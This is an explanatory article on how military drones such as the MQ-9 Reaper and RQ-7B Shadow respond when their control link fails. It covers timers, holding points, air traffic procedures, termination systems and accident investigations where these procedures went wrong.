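# Lost-link procedures in military drones and incidents where they failed

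## How drones are controlled and what a lost link is

A military drone is an aircraft whose crew stays on the ground and flies it by radio, either directly or through a satellite. The best-known large types are the MQ-1 Predator and its bigger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper, both made by the American company General Atomics. They stay up for many hours, often on a different continent from their crews. The connection between crew and aircraft, called the control link, sometimes breaks. The aircraft keeps flying after a lost link, so its operators store a lost-link procedure on board beforehand. The procedure consists of instructions to circle at a chosen place, fly home, continue the mission, or end the flight.

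Sometimes a lost-link procedure fails or never starts. In 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers over Afghanistan after the crew lost control of it, and in 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170, a stealth reconnaissance drone. Understanding either incident requires knowing how crews control such aircraft.

### The control link

A crew flies a Predator or Reaper from a ground control station, which the U.S. Air Force also calls the cockpit. The Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Predator that vanished in September 2017 describes a basic crew of a pilot, who controls the aircraft and commands the mission, and an enlisted crew member, who operates the sensors and weapons. Because neither is aboard, almost everything they know about the aircraft's height, speed and surroundings reaches them by radio.

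The link's uplink carries commands to the aircraft, and its return link, which many documents call the downlink, carries the aircraft's position, condition and video back to the crew. Either can fail alone, so a pilot may be able to send commands but not see how the aircraft responds, or may still receive data and video after losing control.

Both halves of the link can travel by either of two paths. On a line-of-sight link, an antenna on the ground exchanges signals directly with the aircraft. The delay is negligible, but hills and the curve of the Earth can block the signal. Over flat ground, the radio horizon is roughly 4.12 × √h kilometres away, where h is the aircraft's height in metres. With a strong enough transmitter, an antenna at ground level can therefore reach a drone flying at 13,000 feet from about 260 kilometres away, but a drone at 1,000 feet from only about 70. A drone that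 descends too far loses this link even if every radio is working.

Satellite relay lets operators control a drone beyond the horizon, but it adds a delay. The relay is usually a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up. A command travels up to the satellite and down to the aircraft, and the picture showing its effect returns the same way. The round trip is about 144,000 kilometres, which takes nearly half a second at the speed of light, and the equipment adds further delay.

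### Launch crews and mission crews

A half-second delay matters a great deal just above a runway, though it matters little in cruising flight. "The time delay is not optimal for taking off and recovering aircraft," a Predator pilot told U.S. Air Forces Central, which runs American air operations in the Middle East. To deal with this, the Air Force divided the flight between two crews.

Clausen's *Flying the RPA mission* describes how crews share control of a drone during a flight. A launch and recovery crew near the airfield takes off using a line-of-sight radio link in the C band. The crew climbs, powers up the aircraft's satellite terminal, which uses the higher-frequency Ku band, and hands the aircraft to a mission crew in the United States. The mission crew flies the mission, with fresh crews rotating through the station, then flies the aircraft back towards base and returns it to the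 first crew for landing. The launch and mission crews can be very far apart. For a Reaper that crashed into the sea in September 2023, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* places the launch crew in Africa and the mission crew at an Air National Guard base in Ohio.

Under this arrangement, the people flying the aircraft when the link fails usually cannot land it. Most Reaper crews had never launched or landed one, according to Munguia in *SLR*, an Air Force article on the service's move to automatic landing. Someone else, at an airfield with the right antenna, has to be ready to take over.

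One Reaper was lost because the crew assigned to land it got control too late. Its starter-generator had failed, leaving it on battery power. According to the U.S. Air Force investigation, the mission crew turned off non-essential systems, programmed a route to an emergency landing crew, and then switched off the satellite link to save current, relying on the autopilot to fly the aircraft until the landing crew took over. The landing crew established an uplink and gained control, but by then the battery voltage was too low for a safe attempt at the airfield, and supervisors told the crew to ditch the aircraft in the mountains.

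### What the autopilot can do alone

An autopilot of this kind can hold a height and heading and follow a stored list of points. Its other abilities vary by type, and makers' descriptions can mislead. General Atomics said the Predator B, its name for the Reaper design, could fly fully autonomously. After one crashed in 2006, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, described more limited abilities in its *Safety Recommendation* (2007). The NTSB reported that a Predator B without a link would fly a loop of preset positions and altitudes until someone restored the link or it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the loop. It could not land, or reopen its own fuel valve and restart a stopped engine.

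For an aircraft like that, "returning to base" means flying to a place where a crew can regain control of it over a line-of-sight link. *UAS Contingency Management*, a study by Fern, Rorie and Shively of how air traffic controllers handle drone emergencies, describes a stored path that leads home for this reason as the typical arrangement. If no crew is waiting there, or its equipment is down, the aircraft can only circle when it arrives.

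Other types can land themselves. General Atomics designed the MQ-9B, a later relative of the Reaper, to take off and land automatically, whereas pilots still landed the standard MQ-9A by hand as of 2018 (AIN, *GA-ASI Demonstrates Satcom Launch and Recovery of Its Latest UAV*). In the demonstration that article covers, a crew in California used only a satellite link to taxi an MQ-9B about 300 miles away in Arizona and put it through six automatic takeoffs and landings. The Air Force has since been bringing automatic landing to its own Reapers. Crews still supervise, and Munguia notes that they can intervene immediately if something looks unsafe. An automatic landing supervised by a connected crew does not prove that the aircraft can land with nobody connected.

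A drone flying home autonomously may still need its crew to act for it to land safely. In August 2021, an RQ-4B Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance drone, had to return to Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota on a preprogrammed route after a workstation in its ground control station froze. According to Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released*, the drone did not descend as planned because the pilot had failed to sever the ground communications interface before the aircraft reached the start of its approach. It crashed in a field near the base.

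### Why links fail

Most causes of a lost link are ordinary. A ridge may come between the antenna and the aircraft, the aircraft may fly out of range, or a console may freeze, as the Global Hawk's did. Crews can also disrupt each other's links. In Kuwait in September 2020, a Reaper was rolling out after landing when another unit's crew tried to launch a different Reaper on the same line-of-sight frequency. The first aircraft lost its uplink, turned left out of control and ran off the runway. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021) describes the damage as catastrophic.

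Satellite problems can also cause a lost link. Investigators blamed the loss of a satellite link for the crash of a Predator in south-eastern Turkey in August 2017, according to Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019). The aircraft never attempted its emergency mission, the stored route that a Predator or Reaper should fly after losing its link.

Power failure is worse than the other causes of a lost link because it can also leave the aircraft without the electricity it needs to fly its stored route. On one Predator, a short circuit in a single circuit board drew more current than both alternators could supply, and then drained both batteries. The U.S. Air Force investigation concluded that the aircraft could then neither maintain its satellite link nor stay in the air. Meanwhile, the crew had worked through the lost-link checklists and calculated when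 the aircraft should return.

Sometimes the cause of a lost link is never found. In September 2017, a Predator was flying normally at 13,000 feet, about 16 hours into its mission, when a relief crew took over the controls. Within a minute, the crew had lost both the video and the command link. Neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could locate the aircraft with any certainty, either at its last position or along its emergency route. The weather was fine and the maintenance records were clean. Engineers found no cause in the cockpit's data logs, and the wreckage had not been found when the investigation closed.

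An enemy can cause a lost link by jamming, which drowns the radio signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Unmanned Systems Technology's *Impact of Jamming & Spoofing on GNSS Positioning* explains the mechanism for satellite navigation, and it is the same for a control link. Every receiver has some background noise, and a jammer raises it until the real signal no longer stands out. A ridge, a failed satellite terminal and an enemy jammer can all produce the same symptom on board the drone, which is that valid commands stop arriving. An enemy able to jam the link may therefore be able to trigger the lost-link procedure at a chosen moment.

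### Lost link and other emergencies

A lost link means that the crew can no longer command the aircraft, monitor it, or both. Official definitions differ in detail. The Air Force's report on the vanished Predator mentions only the loss of the satellite link. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2025) from the FAA, the American civil aviation regulator, adds that the aircraft will then perform "a predictable or planned maneuver". The glossary uses a separate term, flyaway, for cases where the pilot has no control and the aircraft does something unplanned.

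This division suits air traffic controllers, who mainly want to know where the aircraft is going, but it makes following the procedure part of the definition of "lost link". For studying accidents, it is clearer to separate the loss of the link from the aircraft's response. After losing its link, an aircraft either follows its lost-link procedure or becomes a runaway, out of its crew's control and off its programmed path.

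Loss of navigation is a separate failure, and it can happen while the control link is working perfectly. A jammer can drown out the satellite navigation signal, leaving the drone unable to determine its position. Spoofing means sending false navigation signals so that a receiver computes the wrong position. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), a notice from the avionics maker, says that a spoofer who only partly captures a receiver produces effects much like jamming, while full capture without detection can give misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. A crew with a working link might notice that the camera view and the map disagree. If the link is also lost, the aircraft has to follow a route made of coordinates using only its own estimate of position. Whether something like this happened to the RQ-170 is still in dispute.

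A hijacker sends commands that the aircraft accepts as genuine. The equipment on board detects no loss of link, so the lost-link procedure does not start. Spoofing can divert an aircraft without false commands by making it miscalculate its position.

Finally, an engine failure that has nothing to do with the link can still cause the link to be lost. One example is the Predator B crash near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006, which the NTSB investigated. A General Atomics pilot was flying the aircraft for US Customs and Border Protection when his console froze. He switched control to the second console, normally used by the camera operator, without consulting the checklist. A lever on that console adjusts the camera's iris when the console is used to run the camera, but controls the engine's fuel valve when the console is used to fly the aircraft. The lever was in the middle, its usual position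 for the iris, so switching control cut off the engine's fuel.

When the engine stopped, the aircraft switched to battery power and shut down its satellite link and its transponder, the device that identifies it to air traffic control. The pilot could see that it was losing height but did not know why, and he deliberately sent it into its lost-link procedure. The aircraft began to fly the stored route but sank too low for the ground antenna to reach it, and it came down within 100 yards of a house. The second console had been working throughout, and the NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. The lost-link procedure started as intended, but it was designed for a different emergency, and the autopilot it handed control to could not restart the engine.

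### Why a drone needs a default

A default disposition is what a drone or other system does when nobody can instruct it. A drone has one even if its designers never thought about it and wrote no lost-link procedure. It might, for example, hold its last heading until it hits a hillside or runs out of fuel.

A crewed aircraft with a failed radio is in a much easier position than a drone that has lost its link, because a pilot on board can still make decisions. The FAA treats this case separately, as lost communications, and refers pilots to standing rules. Under the American rule, a pilot in clear weather should stay in it and land as soon as practicable. The pilot can apply that rule with judgement, picking an airfield, avoiding other traffic and changing the plan if the engine runs rough. A control tower can also signal to the aircraft with a light gun, a hand-held lamp that shines a narrow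 white, green or red beam.

A drone that loses its link depends on decisions made in advance by people who did not know where the aircraft would be, what would have failed or who might be underneath. Civil guidance is fairly clear that those decisions should protect other users of the airspace. A circular of the International Civil Aviation Organization, quoted in *Key Risk Areas of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)*, asks for a back-up mode in which the drone reverts to autonomous flight designed to keep them safe. An air force shares that concern, but its drone may also be carrying missiles over an enemy who would like to examine the aircraft. The flight path that is safest for other traffic may not be the best one for preventing the capture of the aircraft or its missiles.

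## From lost signal to programmed flight, step by step

While the link to a Reaper is working, the ground control station sends it a continuous stream of commands. When that stream stops, the aircraft detects a lost uplink and starts an onboard timer. If no command arrives before the timer expires, the flight computer begins the stored procedure. The U.S. Air Force describes this sequence in its report on a Reaper that crashed at Kanoya Air Base, Japan, in August 2023, and calls the waiting period the arming time.

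If the Reaper is below a preset altitude, it first climbs while flying towards a point that usually lies straight ahead along the runway heading. Once it reaches that point and that altitude, it begins its emergency mission. If the uplink returns at any stage, the process resets and the crew regains control.

### Setting the timer

The timer exists because many interruptions are short. The day before the Kanoya accident, someone reported that the same Reaper was losing its link during turns because an antenna was slow to swing towards the ground station. Such a dropout may end as soon as the aircraft straightens out. If the timer is too short, a brief dropout takes the aircraft off its mission and onto a different route. The crew loses sight of whatever it was watching, and air traffic controllers may have to move other aircraft out of the way unnecessarily.

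A timer that is too long leaves the aircraft flying longer with nobody in control. At 90 knots, a drone covers about 700 metres in 15 seconds. That is a small distance at cruising height over open country, but a drone descending at 1,200 feet per minute also loses 300 feet in that time.

A 15-second delay is far too long near the ground. The Reaper at Kanoya lost its uplink just after touching down, applied full power automatically and was back in the air nine seconds later, before a 15-second timer would have run out. The right delay therefore depends on the phase of flight as well as on how often the link drops out.

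### The Shadow's holding point and parachute

The *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures* give a complete sequence for a much smaller aircraft, the RQ-7B Shadow, a US Army reconnaissance drone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, published the document. It is one operator's procedure for flights under an FAA authorisation, and other Shadow units may use different procedures. It is undated but cites airworthiness release RQ-7B20100928, so it was probably written after September 2010.

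Before launch, the crew stores a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" in the mission plan. If the Shadow loses its link, it waits 15 seconds, flies directly to that point and circles. If it has not regained the link after one hour, it cuts its engine to avoid damaging the parachute, then opens the parachute. The crew can open the parachute from the ground only if commands still reach the aircraft, so a Shadow that has lost its uplink has to open it by itself.

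The parachute system works only between 500 and 2,000 feet above the ground. Below 500 feet, the parachute would presumably have too little room to open, and above 2,000 feet the wind could carry the aircraft far from the ditch point. The altitude rule for the flight to the holding point keeps the Shadow inside this band. A Shadow flying at 6,000 feet when the link fails should descend to 2,000 feet, while one assigned to 1,200 feet should stay there.

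The aircraft holds at 2,000 feet, which is also the parachute's upper limit. A small altimeter error, or lower ground than the planner expected, could leave the aircraft too high for the parachute to open. Choosing the ditch point before launch reduces this risk because the planner can check the ground height there.

Like the 15-second limit, the one-hour limit is a compromise, but the stakes are higher. A shorter limit would destroy or damage aircraft that the crew could have recovered, for example by repairing a console or moving to another one. A longer limit would use more fuel, and a Shadow that lost its link late in a flight might not have an hour's fuel left. There is also a risk, as with any system that can end a flight without a command, that it will do so by accident.

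The document covers a failure of voice communications separately. Because the crew can still fly the aircraft, they send the Shadow to the same holding point and try to restore contact. If that fails, they direct the aircraft to an automatic landing.

### When only the return link fails

The aircraft's timer measures how long the uplink has been silent. If only the return link fails, commands still arrive, so the timer never starts and the aircraft keeps responding to a crew that cannot see what it is doing.

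A Predator crashed in this way on 2 February 2016. According to the U.S. Air Force, a landing crew had just taken over the aircraft, which was returning early with a weak turbocharger. During the descent, the pilot selected the landing configuration, which switches off the autopilot's protection against stalling. Within seconds the video and instrument readings began to break up. The pilot announced that the crew had lost the link, but the sensor operator tested the camera and found that it still responded, which showed that the uplink was working.

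The crew could have started the emergency mission by switching off its own transmitter, because a Predator reacts to a deliberate loss of uplink the same way it reacts to an accidental one. A checklist also covered loss of the return link above 2,000 feet, and the investigator concluded that the failure to carry it out caused the crash. The pilot was worried that the weak engine could not keep the aircraft airborne past a populated area on the way to its emergency holding point. The aircraft had recently flown level at 10,000 feet and climbed, so it could probably have made the journey.

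Instead, the pilot kept flying on readings that were intermittent and sometimes wrong. With the engine at idle and the aircraft close to a stall, he commanded a large left rudder and left roll, and the Predator went into a spin. He ordered the antenna off about 85 seconds after first announcing the lost link. By then the emergency mission could not save the aircraft, which hit a field less than a minute later.

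A crew that loses only the return link therefore has to decide to give up the control it still has. That decision is hard when the aircraft is already in trouble and the autopilot may not be able to handle the problem. At Nogales, for example, the autopilot could not restart the stopped engine. In the 2016 case, the engine was weak but running, so the investigator thought the emergency mission would have given the crew enough time to restore the link.

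### Losing the link on the runway

The usual defaults do not suit an aircraft that is still accelerating down a runway, because it cannot circle or fly home until it is airborne. Stopping safely requires a person or system to keep it straight. The Reaper's software can continue the take-off instead. According to the Kanoya report, this high-speed lost-link logic is meant to get the aircraft away from the ground, people and buildings, so that it can regain its link and return if necessary.

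On 13 June 2021, a Reaper crashed while attempting this at a base in the US Central Command region, which covers the Middle East. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, said the aircraft had been pulling to the left and the pilot was steering it back towards the centreline when the return link failed. After that, nobody corrected the pull. The software took over because the aircraft had passed 50 knots and no longer detected an uplink. It continued the take-off, but the Reaper ran off the left side of the runway, struck a sign, damaged its landing gear and caught fire. The loss was about $18 million.

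The investigation blamed the crew for failing to coordinate the power-up of another aircraft near the antenna controlling the take-off. The second aircraft interfered with the return link. AFSOC's account does not explain why the uplink was also lost, but it does show that continuing a take-off works only if the aircraft can stay on the runway until it lifts off.

Interference is a particular danger at an airfield, where several crews may be using antennas close together. The Reaper lost in Kuwait in 2020 left the runway after another crew interfered with its link. An aircraft may therefore be likely to lose its link when it has the least time to respond.

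### When the link comes back

A brief return of the link can do more harm than a continuous outage. In April 2015, a Predator lost its uplink during take-off, and the sensor operator was slow to carry out an emergency procedure that called for quick action. According to the U.S. Air Force, the uplink then returned briefly and transmitted the pilot's right-rudder command, which sent the aircraft sharply back across the centreline. The link failed again, and from that position the Predator had little chance of completing the take-off by itself. It ran onto uneven ground, which tore off its landing gear and tail surfaces.

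The same problem destroyed the Reaper at Kanoya. The pilot had landed by hand and pulled the throttle back to idle, as the flight manual required. The uplink failed three seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft set full power to go around for another approach. The crew saw it climbing away but did not realise that the lost-link software was responsible. The uplink returned six seconds after lift-off.

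Because the pilot had been flying manually when the link failed, the aircraft went back to his current settings, with the throttle still at idle. It stalled four seconds later. He then pushed the throttle fully forward and raised the nose steeply, which made the stall worse. The aircraft hit the runway, and the Air Force put the loss at $21.5 million.

Reaper landing crews had two standard ways to prevent this. They could move their controls to match what the aircraft was doing, or switch off the antenna so that a returning signal would not interrupt the autopilot. This crew did neither, despite an audible alarm, a red warning on the display and a change in the camera picture. The crew had also been having link problems every day.

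The investigator held the crew partly responsible, but the design made the mistake easy because the software handed control back immediately, whether or not the crew was ready. Requiring the pilot to confirm the handover would avoid this problem, but it would also delay the crew in taking over if the autopilot was doing something dangerous.

### Telling air traffic control

Other aircraft may be in the way when a drone turns onto its stored route, so controllers need to know where it is going. The first warning can come from the drone's transponder, which sends a four-digit code to their radar screens. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) introduced 7400 as the code for a lost control link and noted that some drones would continue to use 7600, the ordinary code for radio failure. The FAA's manual for pilots, *AIM* (2023), still allowed for drones that lacked the newer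 code. When a drone sends 7600, a controller cannot tell from the code alone whether its voice radio or its control link has failed.

The code gives no route. The crew has to contact air traffic control, explain the problem and say what it expects the aircraft to do. Controllers should also have the plan in advance. In a May 2024 copy of the FAA's rules for controllers, the paragraph *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* says that a lost-link procedure should include at least:

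- the route, holding points and altitudes
- communications procedures
- places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible

These details may differ for each aircraft and operation, and the FAA requires them to be available to controllers in their simplest form. The FAA has since changed the order containing these rules. The current version, JO 7110.65BB, Change 3, took effect on 9 July 2026 (FAA, 2026).

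If the drone leaves its programmed route, the controller treats it as a different kind of emergency. The Shadow document tells crews to report a runaway drone's last known position and altitude, its direction of flight and how long its fuel will last. That information would matter for an aircraft like the Army Shadow that eventually reached Colorado.

The FAA has also tested how well controllers cope when a drone does follow its procedure. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019), five pairs of controllers handled simulated traffic around an airport. Drones lost their links during departure, arrival or cruise, but their pilots could still talk to the controllers. The researchers had built the lost-link routes into standard published procedures like those crewed aircraft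 use, and the controllers rated these procedures effective. The researchers concluded that procedures might need to differ between airports but should be consistent at each one.

A second experiment measured how much warning controllers need at higher altitudes. In *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop* (2020), Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues had ten controllers each manage a simplified block of airspace over the western United States, without the assistant who often shares the job. After a drone's transponder changed to 7400, the controller waited one or four minutes to learn its route, which arrived on paper, by voice from the drone's pilot, or automatically on the controller's system. The drone then flew straight for another two or four minutes before turning.

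The controllers could tolerate a four-minute wait for the route, though they preferred one minute, and they strongly preferred to receive it automatically. They wanted at least four minutes between receiving the route and the drone's first turn. When they had only two, the drone often turned before they had entered its new route into the system. The researchers recommended giving controllers the route within two minutes and then allowing at least four more before the drone turned.

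A simulator test with ten people cannot establish exact figures, and the preference for more time is unsurprising. The unfinished route entries are stronger evidence because they show two minutes was often not enough time to finish the task.

Under this recommendation, a drone might have to fly straight for six minutes after sending its code. The slower of the two drones in the simulation cruised at 214 knots, so it would travel about 40 kilometres in that time, compared with 1.65 kilometres in 15 seconds. The Shadow can turn much sooner because its procedure keeps it within its assigned airspace. In shared airspace, a drone that turns for its holding point after 15 seconds could surprise the controller responsible for keeping other aircraft away.

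Standard procedures would give controllers less to learn during an emergency. *Guidance Material* (2023), from the American aviation standards body RTCA, recommends such procedures for drones flying on instrument flight plans. It is for civilian aircraft, and when the guidance came out, Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS* noted that the FAA would have to consider it formally before it could become official.

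## Choosing between loitering, returning, continuing and ending the flight

Once the timer has run out, a drone can circle, fly home, continue its mission or end its flight. NATO's *STANAG 4671*, an airworthiness code for military drones, does not prescribe any one of these. Its first edition required each type of drone to try to reconnect automatically and to have an approved lost-link strategy set out in its flight manual. The guidance gave three examples of an emergency procedure: flying to a site where nobody was likely to be killed, heading home to regain the link, and circling a chosen point. Designers could also fit a system that ended the flight immediately, either alone or with one of these procedures. Continuing the mission was not among the examples, though the list was not exhaustive. A newer edition, NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019),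 has replaced that text.

### What "fail-safe" means for a drone

A fail-safe machine ends up in a harmless state when something breaks. A lift whose cable snaps, for instance, clamps itself to its rails. A drone in flight has no such state, because it cannot just stop. Its operator has to decide whether the default response to a lost link should mainly protect the people below, the aircraft, its secrets or the mission.

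These aims can require different defaults. Suppose a reconnaissance drone loses its link over enemy territory. Descending by parachute would be safest for anyone below, but it could hand the enemy an intact aircraft. Diving into a hillside would destroy more of the equipment, but might kill someone there. Flying home could save the aircraft and its secrets, but would abandon the mission.

NATO ranked drone failures by the harm they could do to people on the ground or in other aircraft, since nobody is on board. The worst category, "catastrophic", covered uncontrolled flight that could kill someone, including any such flight outside the planned or contingency route. A controlled descent that destroyed the drone but probably killed nobody was one level lower. On this scale, deliberately crashing a drone in an empty field is better than letting it wander. The scale did not include the harm from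 captured secrets or failed missions.

A designer can also rank the aims explicitly. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) does this for the emergency software of a small multi-rotor drone. The design is civil research, although DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded it. Protecting people, property and other aircraft comes first, followed in order by not crashing, keeping control of the drone, keeping track of it, completing the mission, and doing so without a pilot's help. Under this ranking, a drone whose battery is nearly empty should land at once instead of trying to get home. An air force could use the same method but rank avoiding capture above saving the aircraft, which could lead to a very different default.

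### Loitering

A loitering drone circles at a set altitude, either where it lost the link or at a point its crew chose beforehand. It needs a working engine and flight controls, and a good enough estimate of its position to stay in place. Loitering suits brief outages because the crew knows where to find the aircraft and can resume the mission as soon as the link returns.

Cantwell (2021), in *Piloting Unmanned Aircraft with a Computer Mouse*, describes flying to a holding area and waiting there as a common default for the RQ-4D Phoenix, a version of the Global Hawk, after it loses its link. Cantwell, an American general, commanded the NATO force that flies the aircraft. Conditions in the holding area can change during the wait. A storm may move in, or an enemy may bring up a surface-to-air missile, and the crew can no longer move the holding area. The aircraft will also circle until its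 fuel runs out if it is programmed to wait too long.

Over hostile territory, circling also keeps the drone in one place on a regular path, which gives an enemy more time to detect it and makes it easier to hit.

The holding point also affects whether the link comes back. The "Hold" setting on DeltaQuad's Evo Tactical, a small military drone, makes the aircraft orbit wherever the lost-link response began, according to the manual page *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. If a ridge is blocking the signal, the drone may keep circling behind it. A holding point within sight of the antenna avoids this, but the drone has to be able to reach it.

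Holding patterns can also be dangerous near high ground. Molinari's *Global Hawk Operational Overview* describes a command that puts the aircraft into an oval holding pattern but does not guarantee terrain avoidance. A pilot selects this command while the link is working, so it is not the lost-link default, but a stored holding pattern also needs to be checked against the terrain.

When a drone loses its link, climbing is sometimes better than circling. Flight International reported that a Global Hawk lost its link while spiralling down to land at Beale Air Force Base in California. After 30 seconds, it began to climb and sent an alert to air traffic control. The link soon returned and the aircraft resumed its approach. Its maker, Northrop Grumman, thought the aircraft might have entered a dead zone above its ground station. Circling at the same height could have kept it there. Global Hawk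 training flights from Beale stopped after the incident, and the Air Force and the FAA began working on new procedures.

### Returning

A returning drone flies to a place where it can land or where a crew can regain control. Returning usually gives the best chance of saving the aircraft, but it has more requirements than circling. The drone needs enough fuel for the journey and accurate navigation throughout. The route must be clear of high ground, bad weather and enemy missiles. Most Reapers also need a crew with a working antenna at the destination.

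The simplest return route is a straight line. The Evo Tactical's "Return" setting sends it directly to its landing site at a fixed altitude, and it lands by itself. The altitude must clear every obstacle between the site and anywhere the drone might lose its link. A stored route takes more planning but can go around a mountain or a city. The Global Hawk's return-to-base command uses a stored route, which Molinari calls "contingency-2".

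Turning for home can also put the drone in the way of other aircraft. Fern and colleagues tested this at NASA by having twelve retired air traffic controllers handle simulated traffic approaching Los Angeles, including a drone modelled on the Predator. When the drone lost its link, it turned back after one minute, turned back after eight minutes, or stayed on its planned course.

The controllers preferred the drone to stay on course, and preferred a late turn to an early one. However, the researchers found no significant difference in how often aircraft came too close together, how long they took to cross the area or how hard the controllers said they had worked. The controllers were unusually experienced, and the experiment used only one traffic pattern. It is therefore better evidence of what controllers find convenient than of which default is safest. The researchers did not test a drone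 that began circling immediately.

In *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2011) modelled how likely a controller is to notice a lost link before the drone turns. The group, students at George Mason University working for the American research organisation MITRE, fitted a curve to data on how quickly controllers notice a changed transponder code. Controllers took 57 seconds on average. In the model, if the drone waited three minutes before its first manoeuvre, the controller would still be unaware of the lost link in 2.5% of cases.

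The same curve gives an estimate of the effect of shorter delays. The chance that a controller has not noticed the code after t seconds is exp(−((t − 3)/56.7)^1.14), which is about 37% if the aircraft turns after one minute and 84% if it turns after 15 seconds. These figures assume that the code is the controller's only warning, so a quick telephone call from the crew would reduce them.

An unpredictable drone also takes up more airspace. For another simulation, Dean and colleagues assumed that controllers would keep traffic 15 nautical miles from such a drone, compared with 5 from one whose route they knew. Tripling the distance closes nine times as much area to other aircraft.

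### Continuing

A drone can also continue its mission after losing the link. To do so, it needs reliable navigation and a complete plan that includes the flight home. This default causes little disruption to air traffic because the drone keeps following its existing plan. It also makes sense when the crew expects to lose contact.

DeltaQuad's Evo Tactical officially starts its lost-link response after 60 seconds of silence, and the standard response is to return. By default, however, the drone continues if it is already carrying out a mission plan. DeltaQuad chose this default because loss of communication is expected when the aircraft's "stealth switch" is on, so a missing signal does not show that anything is wrong.

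The main drawback of continuing without a link is that nobody can call the drone back. It would fly on even if a commander cancelled the mission or a crewed aircraft entered the area. If the drone crashes during a planned silence, its crew may not find out until it fails to return. DeltaQuad notes that many local laws require drones to be set to return instead.

Continuing can also mean following an instruction that made sense only while the crew was in contact. If a pilot has paused an Evo Tactical in mid-flight and the link fails while the lost-link response is disabled, the drone will keep holding until contact resumes or a low battery triggers a separate emergency response.

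### Ending the flight

An operator can end a flight by stopping the engine, opening a parachute or commanding a dive. This limits how far a drone can stray, and it may be the only option when the aircraft can no longer navigate. The termination system still has to work after other equipment has failed. NATO required electrically powered emergency recovery systems to use the most reliable supply on board and switch to the battery if the main generators failed. These systems also had to work throughout the drone's range of speeds and altitudes and be protected against accidental activation.

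Even a small drone can kill someone when it comes down. *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) studies a 7-kilogram civilian drone that would carry defibrillators across a city at about 120 metres above the ground. If it fell unchecked, it would hit the ground at about 175 kilometres per hour. A parachute would make it much less dangerous to a pedestrian, but even a gentle landing on a busy road could cause a crash that kills several people.

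Researchers have proposed trying a controlled emergency landing before ending the flight. The drone would use its camera to choose a landing area, avoiding roads and leaving a margin for drift if it had to use its parachute. Initial results were promising, but choosing the area relied on machine-learning software whose safety is hard to guarantee. A Reaper weighs several hundred times as much as the drone in their study, so it would need a much larger empty area.

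NATO's code did not accept blowing the aircraft up in the air as a way of meeting its emergency recovery requirement, though an operator worried about secrets might prefer it. A termination system that meets the code may therefore leave large pieces of the aircraft for an enemy to examine. Explosives could still form part of such a system, with a safety switch for the crew.

### Combining the defaults

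Each default suits a different stage of an emergency, so procedures often use several in order. The Army's Shadow, for example, circles for an hour and then opens its parachute. A Reaper flies its emergency route and then usually waits for a crew to regain control.

The medical drone that Guerin and colleagues studied would choose its response according to what had failed:

- It would hover if an outside service, such as communications, was temporarily unavailable.
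- If communications had failed permanently but it could still navigate, it would return to base.
- If it could no longer navigate but could still control its path, it would attempt an emergency landing.
- If it could neither stay in the air nor land safely, it would stop its engines and open the parachute.

The later responses need less working equipment, so a drone that cannot carry out one may still manage the next. A drone cannot tell a temporary loss of communications from a permanent one, so in practice it has to use a timer to determine when to treat the loss as permanent.

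Shankar and colleagues used very short timers. If their drone goes three seconds without the regular signal from its ground station, it flies to a preset emergency point and loiters there for five seconds. If the link has come back by then, the drone resumes its mission. Otherwise, it returns to its launch site and lands. After a third loss, it returns to the launch site even if the link comes back, because the link is too unreliable. A large drone with a satellite link would need longer timers, since switching between links can take time.

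The drone also needs rules for several failures at once. Shankar and colleagues gave a low battery the highest priority, followed by loss of satellite navigation, straying outside the permitted area and, last, a lost link. A drone with both a lost link and an almost empty battery would therefore land where it was instead of flying to the emergency point.

If the drone loses satellite navigation instead, it hovers for five seconds and then uses its motion sensors to fly back to the last waypoint it completed with a good position fix. It lands there if it still has no satellite signal. The designers chose this waypoint over the emergency point because satellite navigation had recently worked at the waypoint and might not be available at the emergency point.

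This kind of sequence also works better if the drone has more than one way to regain contact. NATO recommended that the drone try to reconnect to any available ground station, as well as the original one. On one Reaper, the landing crew's pilot switched off a modem before landing, which cut the aircraft's connection to the mission crew. According to the U.S. Air Force, interference from another Reaper then cut the landing crew's return link on the final approach. The mission crew could not step in because the modem was off, and the aircraft crashed, at a cost of about $10.3 million.

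### Defaults under constant jamming

Most of these defaults treat a lost link as an exception. Where an enemy jams the link constantly, losing it becomes normal, and the usual responses start to help the enemy. A drone that loiters may never regain contact, because the jammer is still running. If it returns, the enemy can keep it away from an area by jamming the approaches. If it ends its flight after a fixed time, the enemy can destroy it by jamming the link for that long. Under the rule that Shankar and colleagues used, three short bursts of jamming would send a drone home.

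Continuing takes this power away from the enemy if the jammer affects only the control link. The Evo Tactical normally continues when it loses the link during a mission. Its manual gives planned radio silence as the reason and does not mention jamming, but the drone would respond the same way to both. It is unclear whether air forces made similar changes to their larger drones in 2025 and 2026, because they seldom publish these settings.

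NATO's airworthiness code excludes deliberate interference with the control link from its scope, and Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority lists the same exclusion. A drone can therefore comply with the code and still have a default lost-link response that an enemy could easily exploit.

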